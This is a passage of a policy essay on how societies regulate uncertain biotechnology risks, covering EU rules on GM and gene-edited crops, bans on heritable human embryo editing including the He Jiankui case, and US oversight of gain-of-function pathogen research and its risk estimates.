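Approvals resumed after 2004, but mostly for imports. Nearly all commercial planting is of one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize called MON810 that the EU approved in 1998, and most of it is in Spain. In 2015 the EU amended the directive so that governments could ban the cultivation of an approved crop on grounds such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, without having to show any risk to health or the environment. Nineteen member states used the new power that year, two of them for only part of their territory.

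These opt-outs are weak evidence about how societies respond to uncertain danger, because a government may use them without claiming any danger. They also make it harder to estimate how much the approval rules have limited planting. GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* attributes the near absence of GM crops from European fields to opposition from consumers and the market. If that is at least partly right, faster approvals would have increased planting by less than the industry supposes.

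By then a new technique had made the legal definition harder to apply. CRISPR, which scientists first described as an editing tool in 2012, lets breeders change DNA at a chosen place, for example by deleting a few letters of a plant's genetic code without adding anything from another species. French farming and environmental groups asked whether such plants fell under the exemption for mutagenesis, and in July 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that they did not. The exemption covered only techniques with a long safety record. The judges thought newer techniques might carry risks similar to those of inserting foreign genes, and that exempting them would defeat the directive's precautionary purpose.

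The ruling is hard to fault as a reading of the 2001 text. But the outcome was odd, because a plant with many random mutations from radiation needed no authorisation, while a plant with a single deliberate mutation needed the full procedure. The ruling was also difficult to enforce. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) acknowledges that no laboratory method can distinguish an edited plant from a conventional plant with the same DNA sequence. An inspector who suspects an illegal import may have to rely on the breeder's paperwork.

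### Unapproved plants that got through

Inserted foreign genes are much easier to detect if someone looks for them. Three cases suggest how well the system has worked even for these genes.

Between 2001 and 2004, Syngenta accidentally sold American farmers maize seed containing Bt10, an unapproved relative of its approved Bt11 maize. Both make the same insecticidal protein, but Bt10 also carries a gene for resistance to the antibiotic ampicillin. The 2001 directive had told governments to phase out such genes where they might do harm. Some of the maize had already reached Europe as animal feed when the mistake became public in March 2005. The EU then required laboratory certificates for the American maize products most likely to contain Bt10.

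LL601 was an experimental herbicide-tolerant rice that Aventis CropScience stopped testing in 2001 without seeking approval anywhere. Bayer bought the company the next year. In 2006 commercial tests found traces of LL601 in American long-grain rice, and European authorities soon found it in products on sale. American investigators could not determine how it got into the food supply. The EU again demanded certificates, and exports collapsed. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay American rice growers up to $750 million.

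Genetically modified orange petunias escaped notice for longest, and garden centres across Europe and North America sold them for years. In 2015 a Finnish plant scientist, Teemu Teeri, saw some in a planter in Helsinki and wondered about the colour, because petunias are not naturally orange. He remembered a German experiment from the 1980s that had produced the colour with a maize gene. Tests confirmed that the plants carried the gene, and in 2017 the Finnish authorities had them withdrawn from sale.

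Companies, customers and a botanist discovered all three cases, rather than EU inspectors. Once alerted, the authorities acted quickly, and border controls worked because importers could not sell their goods without a certificate. No one appears to have become ill in any of the cases. The losses from LL601 came from closed markets rather than from the rice itself, so whether to attribute them to the contamination or to the rules depends on whether one thinks the rules were needed.

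### Evidence on safety

The most thorough review is *Genetically Engineered Crops*, which a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published in 2016. The committee examined about 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that foods from GM crops posed a greater risk to human health than foods from conventional crops.

As part of its evidence, the committee compared long-term trends in cancer, obesity, diabetes, coeliac disease, autism and other conditions in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten much less of it. It found no differences that it could attribute to GM food. Precautionary rules usually lack even a rough comparison like this. National statistics could miss a small or slow effect, but a large and fairly rapid one should have shown up.

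The committee found no conclusive evidence that the crops themselves had damaged the environment, but it called the spread of herbicide-resistant weeds a major agricultural problem. These weeds spread because farmers had sprayed the same weedkiller year after year on crops that tolerated it. The committee also found no sign in American data that GM crops had sped up the long-term growth in yields, which matters for estimating how much European farmers have lost by not growing them.

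Interia's *Nie wiemy, jaki to może mieć wpływ na ludzi*, a Polish news report, includes a European Parliament summary of more recent assessments of gene editing. According to the summary, EFSA and several national academies concluded that gene-edited plants pose no hazards beyond those of conventional breeding if their edits are limited and of a kind that conventional breeding could also produce.

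### Golden Rice and the price of delay

The best-known estimate of the harm caused by caution concerns Golden Rice, a crop meant for Asia. Its added genes make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body converts into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in poor countries. Critics argue that European policy encouraged governments elsewhere to distrust GM crops, and that children died as a result.

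In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman tried to explain why India had not approved Golden Rice. They used a real-options model, which treats approval as an investment that a government can make now or postpone. Waiting has value if approval is hard to reverse and better information may arrive, so a rational government approves only when the expected benefits exceed the costs by at least the value of waiting. Because India had not approved the rice, they inferred that its decision-makers must have attached a cost to approval of at least $199 million a year for about a decade. Using earlier estimates of how much disease the rice would prevent, they estimated the health loss over the same period at about 1.4 million life years.

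The $199 million is an inference about what officials must have believed, not a measure of the damage done by the delay, and it holds only if they weighed costs and benefits as the model assumes. The estimate of life years is closer to a measure of damage, but it assumes that Golden Rice was ready for use in the early 2000s.

That assumption is doubtful. The version announced in 2000 was a prototype with little beta-carotene, and researchers did not report a much richer one until 2005. Breeders then had to cross the trait into varieties farmers would want to grow. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which led this work in the Philippines, acknowledged that its test variety had yielded less than the ordinary rice it was meant to match. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover have argued that such problems delayed the rice more than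 activists or regulators did. Regulation probably also made the breeding slower and more expensive, but a fair estimate would attribute only part of the delay to it. The link to Europe is even weaker, because India made its own decision.

The Philippines offers a clearer example of precaution stopping a finished crop. Its government approved Golden Rice for commercial growing in 2021, after food regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States had accepted it as safe to eat, and farmers began planting it. In April 2024 the country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit after a challenge by a farmers' network, Greenpeace and others. The court cited the precautionary principle and a lack of scientific agreement about safety. Unfinished breeding therefore cannot explain the delay after 2024. How many children the delay harmed depends on how much of the rice they would have eaten and how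 well other programmes were supplying vitamin A.

### Ecology and market power

Governments can have reasons to be cautious about a crop even if it is safe to eat. Pollen carries genes into neighbouring fields and sometimes into wild relatives, and nobody can withdraw a gene once it has spread. Crops engineered to kill pests can also harm insects that farmers want to keep, such as pollinators. Patents may let a few companies control what farmers plant and what other breeders can use.

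These concerns are serious, but not all of them are specific to genetic modification. The European Parliament and Council accept in the 2026 regulation that careless use of herbicide-tolerant crops can produce resistant weeds however the crops were bred. A rule based on the trait would address that danger more directly. Concentration in the seed market should be addressed through patent or competition law, and a costly approval procedure may make it worse, since large companies can afford it more easily than small ones.

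### The 2026 regulation on new genomic techniques

The EU has given up part of its method-based trigger. On 17 June 2026 it adopted Regulation 2026/1388, which covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis (changing DNA at a chosen place) or cisgenesis (inserting DNA from the same plant or one it could be bred with). The regulation sorts these plants into two categories.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
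|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those that could also arise in nature or through conventional breeding | All other plants from these techniques |
| Before release | Authorities verify that the plant meets the criteria | Risk assessment and authorisation under GMO law |
| Labels | On seed and other planting material only | On products, as GMOs |
| National cultivation bans | No GMO opt-out | Still possible |
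| Organic farming | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A category 1 plant produced by targeted mutagenesis may have deletions of any length, but each substitution or insertion may involve no more than 20 nucleotides, the letters of the DNA code. Any one protein-coding sequence may contain at most three such changes. Longer insertions are allowed if the sequence already exists in the breeders' gene pool and does not create a new combination by interrupting one of the plant's own genes. The total may not exceed 20 changes per set of chromosomes, so a plant with several sets may have more. The conventionally bred offspring of a qualifying plant also qualify.

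Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide cannot get category 1 status, however small the edit. The old law still covers plants with genes from species they could not be crossed with, and all modified animals and microbes.

The EU's new law regulates plants partly by their final characteristics and partly by the process that created them. The size and number of the genetic changes now matter, as do two traits. But a breeder who produces herbicide tolerance with CRISPR needs GMO authorisation, while one who produces it with chemicals still does not. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* therefore overstates the change when it says that final characteristics will replace process as the basis for regulation.

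Opponents object to the counting of DNA changes. Eight companies and four farming associations asked the EU's General Court in September 2026 to annul the regulation. Their lawyer, Gerd Winter, argues in the German newspaper taz (*Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen*) that even a small change to DNA can greatly affect how a plant functions. He is right, but the same is true of the natural and chemically induced mutations that the EU has never regulated as GMOs. His other complaint is harder to answer. He says pollen from category 1 plants will spread into the fields of farmers who have promised their customers GM-free crops, and these farmers could lose contracts or certification. The regulation excuses organic farmers for traces they could not avoid, but it cannot oblige their customers to accept those traces.

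Slovakia has brought its own case before the Court of Justice, registered as C-1034/26 according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Its prime minister, Robert Fico, says there is no evidence that the plants are safe for people. The critics had already failed to get patents on these plants restricted in the legislature, according to Shaw's *European Parliament Approves NGT Regulation* (2026), though applicants must disclose the relevant patents they know of. The Commission must also study how patents affect seed prices and competition, starting a year after the first products reach the market.

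The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but the new rules will not apply until 17 July 2028. The European Commission first has to settle the details of how authorities will verify category 1 plants. Until the new rules apply, every gene-edited plant in the EU remains subject to the existing GMO rules. BIO AUSTRIA (2026), an association of Austrian organic farmers, wants no such plants released before the Court of Justice has ruled on Slovakia's case.

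## Heritable editing of human embryos

An edit to a person's DNA is heritable if it reaches the cells that produce eggs or sperm. Doctors already edit the blood-forming cells of patients with sickle cell disease, but these patients can still pass the disease to their children because the treatment doesn't change their eggs or sperm. If a newly fertilised egg is edited, the person who develops from it carries the change in every cell, including their eggs or sperm, and their descendants may inherit it. Biologists call editing blood-forming cells somatic editing, and editing embryos, eggs or sperm germline editing.

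Scientists first reported editing human embryos in 2015, using embryos that could not have become babies. By then dozens of countries had banned starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, some of them about 25 years earlier. They passed these bans before heritable editing was possible, so there could have been no documented harm to respond to.

### Bans older than the technology

The main treaty is the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine (Council of Europe, 1997), which member states signed at Oviedo in Spain and which came into force in December 1999. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if they are not meant to change the genome of any descendants. A cancer drug that damages a patient's sperm as a side effect is therefore lawful.

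*Germline Genetic Modification and Identity* points out that the word "aim" is open to interpretation. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry a little DNA of their own, and faults in it can cause severe disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors combine the parents' nuclear DNA with a donor's healthy mitochondria to spare the child such a disease. A girl born this way will pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children, and lawyers can dispute whether her doctors aimed at that or merely foresaw it.

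Twenty-nine countries had ratified the convention by 2017. Germany and the United Kingdom never joined, but both ban heritable editing in their own law, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*. The convention has a revision procedure, which the NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA lacked at first. A Council of Europe committee used this procedure to re-examine Article 13 and concluded in June 2021 that the conditions for changing the article were not met. The committee has since clarified how the article applies to research, according to the Council of Europe's *Genome editing technologies*.

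National laws vary in what they control. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 makes altering the genetic information of a human germline cell punishable by up to five years in prison. British law focuses on transfer to the womb. It prohibits placing an embryo with altered DNA in a woman, with an exception since 2015 for mitochondrial donation. Fertility clinics are a good point of control because an edited embryo cannot become a child until someone transfers it, and regulators can license and inspect clinics.

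Even countries with liberal rules on embryo research had bans on heritable editing. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* reported in 2014 that, of fourteen countries that allowed research on human embryonic stem cells, thirteen prohibited germline modification. The exception was the United States, which left the matter to its regulators.

### How many countries prohibit it

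Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96 of them. They collected 126 documents, including statutes, regulations, professional guidelines and treaties, and sorted the countries by what the texts permitted. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* gives the results for the 96 countries:

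| Policy | Use in a pregnancy | Laboratory research only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited with exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Indeterminate | 3 | 6 |
| Permitted | 0 | 11 |
| No policy on the point | 18 | 56 |

The count is a better measure of how widely governments disapprove of heritable editing than of how firmly they forbid it. A guideline without penalties counts the same as a criminal statute, and some European countries qualify only because they ratified the Oviedo Convention. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021), in *Response to Levrier re*, defended the method against a critic who disputed the entries for France, Mexico and Japan. They wrote that they had read the texts and counted, and had not tried to examine each policy in its national context. Two of the survey's four authors work for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns on this issue, but anyone can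 check the entries against the published legal excerpts.

The excerpts in *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6* also show how wide the exceptions are. Panama punishes people who alter human genes, unless they do it to eliminate or reduce a genetic defect or serious illness. The United Arab Emirates bars clinics from making "non-therapeutic" modifications. A company that wanted to prevent an inherited disease could argue that neither rule applied to it.

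### The American budget rider

The United States controls heritable editing through the budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must clear experimental treatments before anyone tries them on people. Since December 2015, Congress has attached a condition to that budget, known as a rider, that bars officials from acknowledging an application for a trial involving a heritable change to an embryo. The law treats the application as never received, so the trial may not begin. If the rider had only stopped officials from reading applications, trials might have started by default, because a company may normally begin a trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application unless the agency objects.

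The rider expires with each budget (Cohen and Adashi, 2016, *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline*). It nearly lapsed in 2019, when Sanford Bishop, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, left it out of his draft bill. He then agreed to restore it as a safeguard until the committees that set policy took up the question (Roll Call, 2019, *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research*). Robert Aderholt, who had introduced the rider, said that editing embryos had "too many unknowns, too many unintended consequences", as Scientific American reported. Nita Lowey, who chaired the full committee, objected that the rider blocked every application regardless of its merits. The House bill for the 2027 budget keeps the rider (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*).

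Lowey had a point, because Congress can reconsider the rider each year, but the agency best able to judge new evidence is not allowed to review it. The rider also blocks mitochondrial donation, which Congress hardly discussed. British doctors reported in July 2025 that eight children had been born after the procedure, so blocking it is one identifiable drawback of the American rule.

### What safety data could settle

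Some governments prohibit heritable editing mainly because it might injure the child. India forbids germline therapy "under the present state of knowledge", and Iran forbids the transfer of edited embryos until scientists have made the methods safe. They had good reason for concern. The usual tool, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts both strands of the DNA, and *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that in human embryos this has caused large unintended changes, possibly even the loss of a whole chromosome. Hunt also describes two new studies that edited embryos much more precisely with base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands.

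Better tools could eventually overcome the safety objection, but laboratory work cannot show how an edited child will fare at fifty or whether her children will be healthy. That evidence can come only from births, which the bans prevent. This is an awkward case of Collingridge's dilemma, because the experiment would last for generations and its subjects could not withdraw.

Many critics object to heritable editing because the people it would affect do not exist yet and so cannot consent. But nobody consents to inheriting Huntington's disease either, and parents routinely make irreversible choices for their children. The objection is strongest where an edit is dangerous or serves the parents' tastes more than the child's health. Good safety data would weaken the objection but not eliminate it.

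Fear of eugenics is different, because evidence that editing is safe might increase it. Parents who would never risk a dangerous procedure to have a taller child might accept a safe one. Chile's law prohibits all eugenic practices except genetic counselling, and France's civil code forbids anyone to undermine the integrity of the human species. *Some present and future ethical dilemmas surrounding advancements in in vitro fertilization* attributes Oviedo's ban to scientific uncertainty, but the convention's explanatory report also mentions a fear that people would breed individuals or whole groups with chosen characteristics. Europeans had reason to fear this, because Nazi Germany had forcibly sterilised about 400,000 people in the name of heredity, without any gene technology.

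*Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* found that most of the ethics statements it reviewed opposed heritable editing "at the current time". A rule based on present ignorance is effectively a moratorium, unlike a ban on altering the species. The near-unanimity in the survey may therefore last only as long as the technique is unsafe.

### The He Jiankui case

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR-Cas9. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells, so that the girls would resist the virus. Their father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection in such cases by washing the sperm. The girls therefore bore the risks of editing for very little medical benefit.

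Since 2003, Chinese guidelines had prohibited implanting a genetically modified embryo in a womb, though researchers could keep one in the laboratory for up to 14 days. The guidelines carried no criminal penalty. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* lists China with India, Ireland and Japan as countries that relied on guidelines, which are harder to enforce than laws.

Ethics review should have stopped the experiment, but investigators in Guangdong province found that He Jiankui had forged the approval. China also barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so he arranged for other men to take the fathers' blood tests. According to the court that later tried him, the doctors who transferred the embryos did not know about the editing.

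Some scientists abroad knew more than the Chinese authorities did. Matthew Porteus of Stanford later said he had heard about He Jiankui's plan and tried to talk him out of it. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email and replied that he disapproved. Neither made it public. The journalist Antonio Regalado reported the trial in MIT Technology Review after finding it in a Chinese registry. His report appeared two days before an international summit on genome editing opened in Hong Kong.

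He Jiankui had already prepared videos to announce the births himself, so the secret would have come out anyway. A scientist who wanted customers more than fame would be harder to catch. The lack of any known repeat is reassuring, but it would be stronger evidence if inspectors had discovered the first case.

In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of illegal medical practice. By then a third edited child had been born. The court fined He three million yuan and sentenced him to three years in prison, the maximum for the basic offence. His colleagues received lighter sentences. The charge, under Article 336 of the Criminal Law, applies only to people who practise medicine without a qualification, so a licensed physician who did the same thing might have escaped it.

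China closed that gap with an amendment that took effect in March 2021. Implanting an edited human embryo is now a crime in itself, punishable by up to three years in prison in serious cases and seven in especially serious ones. Legislators were responding to a real breach this time, though still not to a documented injury. He Jiankui says the children are healthy, but no independent doctor has published an examination of them.

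### Small demand and new companies

Prison and disgrace probably deterred others from imitating him, but few couples had much reason to want their embryos edited. People who carry a serious genetic disease can usually create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test them and transfer one without the mutation. If one parent carries a single copy of a dominant mutation, about half of the embryos should be free of it. Couples need editing to have a healthy child related to both of them only when every embryo would inherit the disease, which is rare. Opponents of embryo editing made much the same argument when Congress debated the rider in 2019, according to Northwest Public Broadcasting's *U.S. House Committee Votes To Continue Ban On Genetically Modified Babies*.

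Embryo testing does not help everyone. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Nicole Ezra, who has an inherited condition that causes bowel cancer. Several rounds of IVF gave her and her husband one healthy embryo, and she miscarried. The couple have since invested in Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to correct mutations like hers, and donated three affected embryos to it. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, says that hundreds of millions of people have such inherited diseases. Far fewer people have a medical need for embryo editing, since most of those who want children could use embryo testing instead.

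Origin is one of several new American companies in the field, including Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, with similar ambitions. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that Tie started Origin after her previous company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026. So far the rider seems to be having its intended effect on Origin. The company tests its gene-editing tools on cells in the lab, which is legal, and Tie hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban. But Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, told NPR that he worries the company is moving too fast and that a mistake would set the whole field back.

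Demand for editing would be much larger if it could make children smarter or taller, and companies already screen embryos for intelligence and height. Editing for these traits is far harder than correcting one faulty gene, because thousands of genetic variants each contribute a little. Still, Undark found open interest in engineering smarter and stronger people at a 2025 Berkeley conference of investors, scientists and prospective parents.

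Scientific bodies have become more willing to ask for a formal stop. In March 2019 an advisory committee of the World Health Organization called it irresponsible for anyone to proceed with heritable editing, but did not recommend a moratorium, as *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology* recounts. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members develop somatic treatments and would suffer if a scandal over edited babies turned the public against gene editing in general. This gives them a commercial motive for caution, but does not weaken the safety argument.

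South Africa may have moved towards permitting heritable editing, but its law is unclear. Its 2024 research ethics guidelines set out conditions for the practice, and critics accused the country of becoming the first to allow it. Yet a South African statute forbids manipulating the genetic material of embryos for reproductive cloning, which it defines as manipulating genetic material "in order to achieve the reproduction of a human being". Read literally, this definition covers heritable editing, but the ban does not apply if "cloning" has its ordinary meaning. Participants in a national dialogue at the University of Pretoria have since discussed whether the country should allow heritable editing at all.

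A single permissive country could matter a great deal, because patients can travel. The American bioethicist R. Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism". Her fear has some basis in mitochondrial donation, which clinics in countries without regulation now routinely sell to foreigners, according to an investigation by the medical news site STAT. The prohibition on heritable editing has survived one serious breach, but it has not yet been tested by a safe product with many willing buyers.

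## Gain-of-function research on pathogens

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or enhanced properties. Much of it is routine, but the dispute is about experiments that might make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. The United States controls these experiments mainly through grant money, as it did with recombinant DNA. It paused funding for some of them in 2014, replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017 and prohibited funding for the most dangerous ones in 2026. Nobody has shown that a pathogen enhanced in a laboratory has caused an outbreak, though some people believe that COVID-19 began that way.

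### The ferret experiments of 2011

H5N1 is a bird influenza virus that people occasionally catch from poultry. By early 2012, more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections had died. The true death rate was probably lower, since doctors would have missed mild cases. The virus had not caused a pandemic because it rarely spread between people.

Two research groups, both with NIH funding, tested whether H5N1 could gain the ability to spread between mammals through the air. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They used ferrets, which catch and spread influenza much as people do. Fouchier's group altered H5N1 and let it adapt to ferrets, while Kawaoka's group made a hybrid of H5N1 and the human strain behind the 2009 pandemic. Both viruses spread through the air to ferrets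 in neighbouring cages. The ferrets infected this way survived, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. But many scientists had doubted that H5N1 could ever spread this way between mammals, and the results made that doubt much harder to maintain.

People worried that the virus might escape and that someone might use the published methods to make a weapon. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, first recommended publishing the two papers with some details removed. In early 2012 officials called the board to Maryland to consider new drafts. A foreign government had judged one draft too risky to post or email, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). The board voted to publish both papers in full. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, was persuaded that the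 information would help public health officials, but he remembers wondering "what if something bad does happen?"

Scientists still disagree about how much the experiments helped. Kawaoka says they showed that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccines. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch doubts that such findings reliably predict what viruses will do in nature. He cites a mutation that crippled a common influenza strain when virologists inserted it in the laboratory. As the strain continued to evolve in nature, the same mutation later became an advantage and helped a drug-resistant version spread around the world.

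### From a voluntary pause to a funding pause

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on work to make H5N1 more transmissible, but the pause lasted a year. Like the signatories of the Berg letter, they paused their own experiments, and they stopped a type of work rather than a list of projects. This gave governments time to write rules. In February 2013, a month after the pause ended, the US government published new funding requirements for research on H5N1 and 14 other agents. *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) describes them as a direct response to the controversy. *Dangerous Research Regs Released*, in The Scientist, reports that a further policy in September 2014 required federally funded scientists to alert their institutions to possible misuse of work on 15 pathogens.

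None of these rules stopped the research. Accidents in government laboratories did more to bring about a pause. In June 2014 dozens of employees of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have come into contact with live anthrax. In July someone found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storage room at NIH, and news broke that the CDC had shipped a dangerous influenza virus by mistake. Nobody fell ill, and none of the accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment, but they made it harder to trust assurances about containment. That month Lipsitch helped organise a meeting of about 20 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who called for a rigorous assessment of risks and benefits. Hundreds of scientists signed their statement, and hundreds signed a rival one, organised by virologists, that expressed confidence in existing safety standards.

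In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. It also asked researchers who were already funded to pause voluntarily. Work on naturally occurring viruses could continue if it was unlikely to enhance them, and agencies could exempt projects urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers needed to adapt the virus to mice because ordinary mice do not catch MERS and so cannot be used to test treatments.

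The pause was to last until the government had assessed the research and written a policy. It also affected work outside its stated scope. Christopher Brooke, a virologist at the University of Illinois, told Undark that his grant was on hold for a few months, although he considered his influenza strain low-risk. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to stop all his laboratory work on seasonal influenza, and suspects that reviewers misunderstood it. When Seema Lakdawala received a shipment of weakened bird flu viruses in 2017, her university's safety officers brought the police to confiscate them. She says the university later acknowledged that the viruses were not dangerous. Because of the rules and the suspicion around them, Lakdawala now avoids such work, even though no rule prohibited it.

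### Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate

In 2014, Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, tried to estimate how many deaths to expect for each year that a high-containment laboratory works on a virulent influenza virus that spreads easily.

Federal records for 2004 to 2010 showed four infections among workers in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. Simulations suggested that a single infected worker would have a 5 to 60 per cent chance of starting widespread transmission. A new influenza pandemic might infect about a third of the world's population, or roughly 2.3 billion people in 2014. The virus might kill 1 per cent of them if it became much milder as it adapted to people, or 60 per cent if it stayed as deadly as H5N1 appeared to be.

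| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker catches the virus, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that this infection starts a pandemic | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic, per laboratory-year | 0.01% | about 0.1% |
| Deaths if there is a pandemic | 23 million | 1.4 billion |
| Expected deaths, per laboratory-year | about 2,000 | 1.4 million |

These figures are averages over very different outcomes. Under the high estimate, a laboratory could expect to cause no pandemic in 999 years out of 1,000 and more than a billion deaths in the remaining one. The high estimate is about 700 times the low one, but even the low one, 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory each year, would be unacceptable in almost any other line of work.

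Fouchier replied that the figure of 0.2 per cent came from laboratories that were not comparable to his. None of the infections it was based on involved a virus, and his laboratory had stricter precautions than an ordinary high-containment laboratory. His staff handled the virus inside sealed cabinets, had been vaccinated against H5N1 and could take antiviral drugs after an exposure. Allowing for these safeguards, he calculated that his work would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

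Fouchier was right that an average over many laboratories may overstate the danger in an unusually careful one. But 33 billion years is more than twice the age of the universe, and nobody can have that much confidence in a model of how people behave in a laboratory. Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards gives a tiny number only if the safeguards fail independently, and a careless or badly managed laboratory may lose several at once. Such a model also leaves out accidents like the CDC's mistaken shipment in 2014, in which a dangerous strain had contaminated a sample of a milder one, so the recipients did not know that they needed special precautions. If there is even a one in a million chance each year that Fouchier's model omits something like this, that chance matters far more than the risk he calculated.

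Neither calculation included benefits. Lipsitch and the epidemiologist Alison Galvani had argued in another paper that year that scientists could get much of the same information from safer experiments, so even a small risk would be hard to justify. Kawaoka denied that the alternatives were good enough.

### The 2017 framework and the three proposals

To settle such questions, NIH commissioned a study from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in Maryland, which delivered a report of about a thousand pages in 2016. Gryphon's analysts thought the records of laboratory accidents were too poor to support absolute probabilities, so they mostly compared the risk of working with an altered strain to that of working with a natural strain in the same laboratory. This avoids much of the argument between Lipsitch and Fouchier, because the accident rate cancels out of the comparison. The analysts concluded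 that most gain-of-function experiments added little to the risk, but a small number could add a great deal. A government cannot use this method to judge whether the total risk is acceptable.

The US government lifted the pause in December 2017 and adopted a framework known as P3CO, for Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight. If a funding agency "reasonably anticipated" that a proposal would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, it had to send the proposal to a Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) committee whose members were anonymous. The committee weighed the risks and benefits and made a recommendation, which the agency did not have to follow.

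In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the committee had reviewed only three proposals in five years. All three came from NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. A number this small is plausible, because Imperiale thinks perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do the most worrying work. But the committee could review only what an agency chose to send, and the agency had to decide for itself what "reasonably anticipated" meant. GAO found that the wording allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*, so HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. GAO recommended a clear standard for the phrase and more openness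 about how the review worked. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, according to MeriTalk.

Emails published by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know suggest how informal such judgments could be. In 2016, during the funding pause, an NIH committee considered a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to the group's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, members had doubts but relied on assumptions and let the project through without deeper checks. The group has long opposed this research, and its account is less neutral than GAO's, but both found that too much depended on how proposals were first sorted.

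The process could be slow for a team that was referred. One scientist, who spoke to Undark anonymously, applied to NIH in February 2022 to study mutations that the COVID-19 virus had already acquired in nature. The team had put them into a weakened version of the original virus. NIH insisted on a P3CO review, for which the team had no template. The team submitted its documents in January 2024 and learned in July that the committee had rejected the project, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

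### Has this research already hurt anyone?

People who claim that gain-of-function research has done harm often cite two outbreaks. The first is the influenza pandemic of 1977, when an H1N1 strain that had vanished in the 1950s reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world, mostly among people too young to have been exposed to it before. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, but this one was almost identical to strains from around 1950, so it had very probably been kept frozen since then. It may have escaped from a laboratory, or a vaccine trial may have used live virus that had not been weakened enough. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall examined the case in 2015 and thought a vaccine trial or something similar was more likely than a laboratory accident.

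Nobody had enhanced the 1977 virus, so the pandemic counts as harm from a related activity rather than from gain-of-function research. It still matters to the argument between Lipsitch and Fouchier because it suggests that a single mistake with a stored virus can start a pandemic.

The other outbreak is COVID-19. The Wuhan Institute of Virology is a few miles from the market linked to many of the first known cases, and it had used NIH money for research on coronaviruses. American intelligence agencies disagree about how the pandemic began. In 2025 the CIA joined the Department of Energy in favouring a laboratory leak, though both had "low confidence" (Zimmer and Anthes, The New York Times, 2025). In a 2021 assessment, the National Intelligence Council and four other agencies favoured a natural origin. Many virologists do too. Felicia Goodrum of the University of Arizona calls a leak plausible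 but not probable, given the evidence that the virus came from animals.

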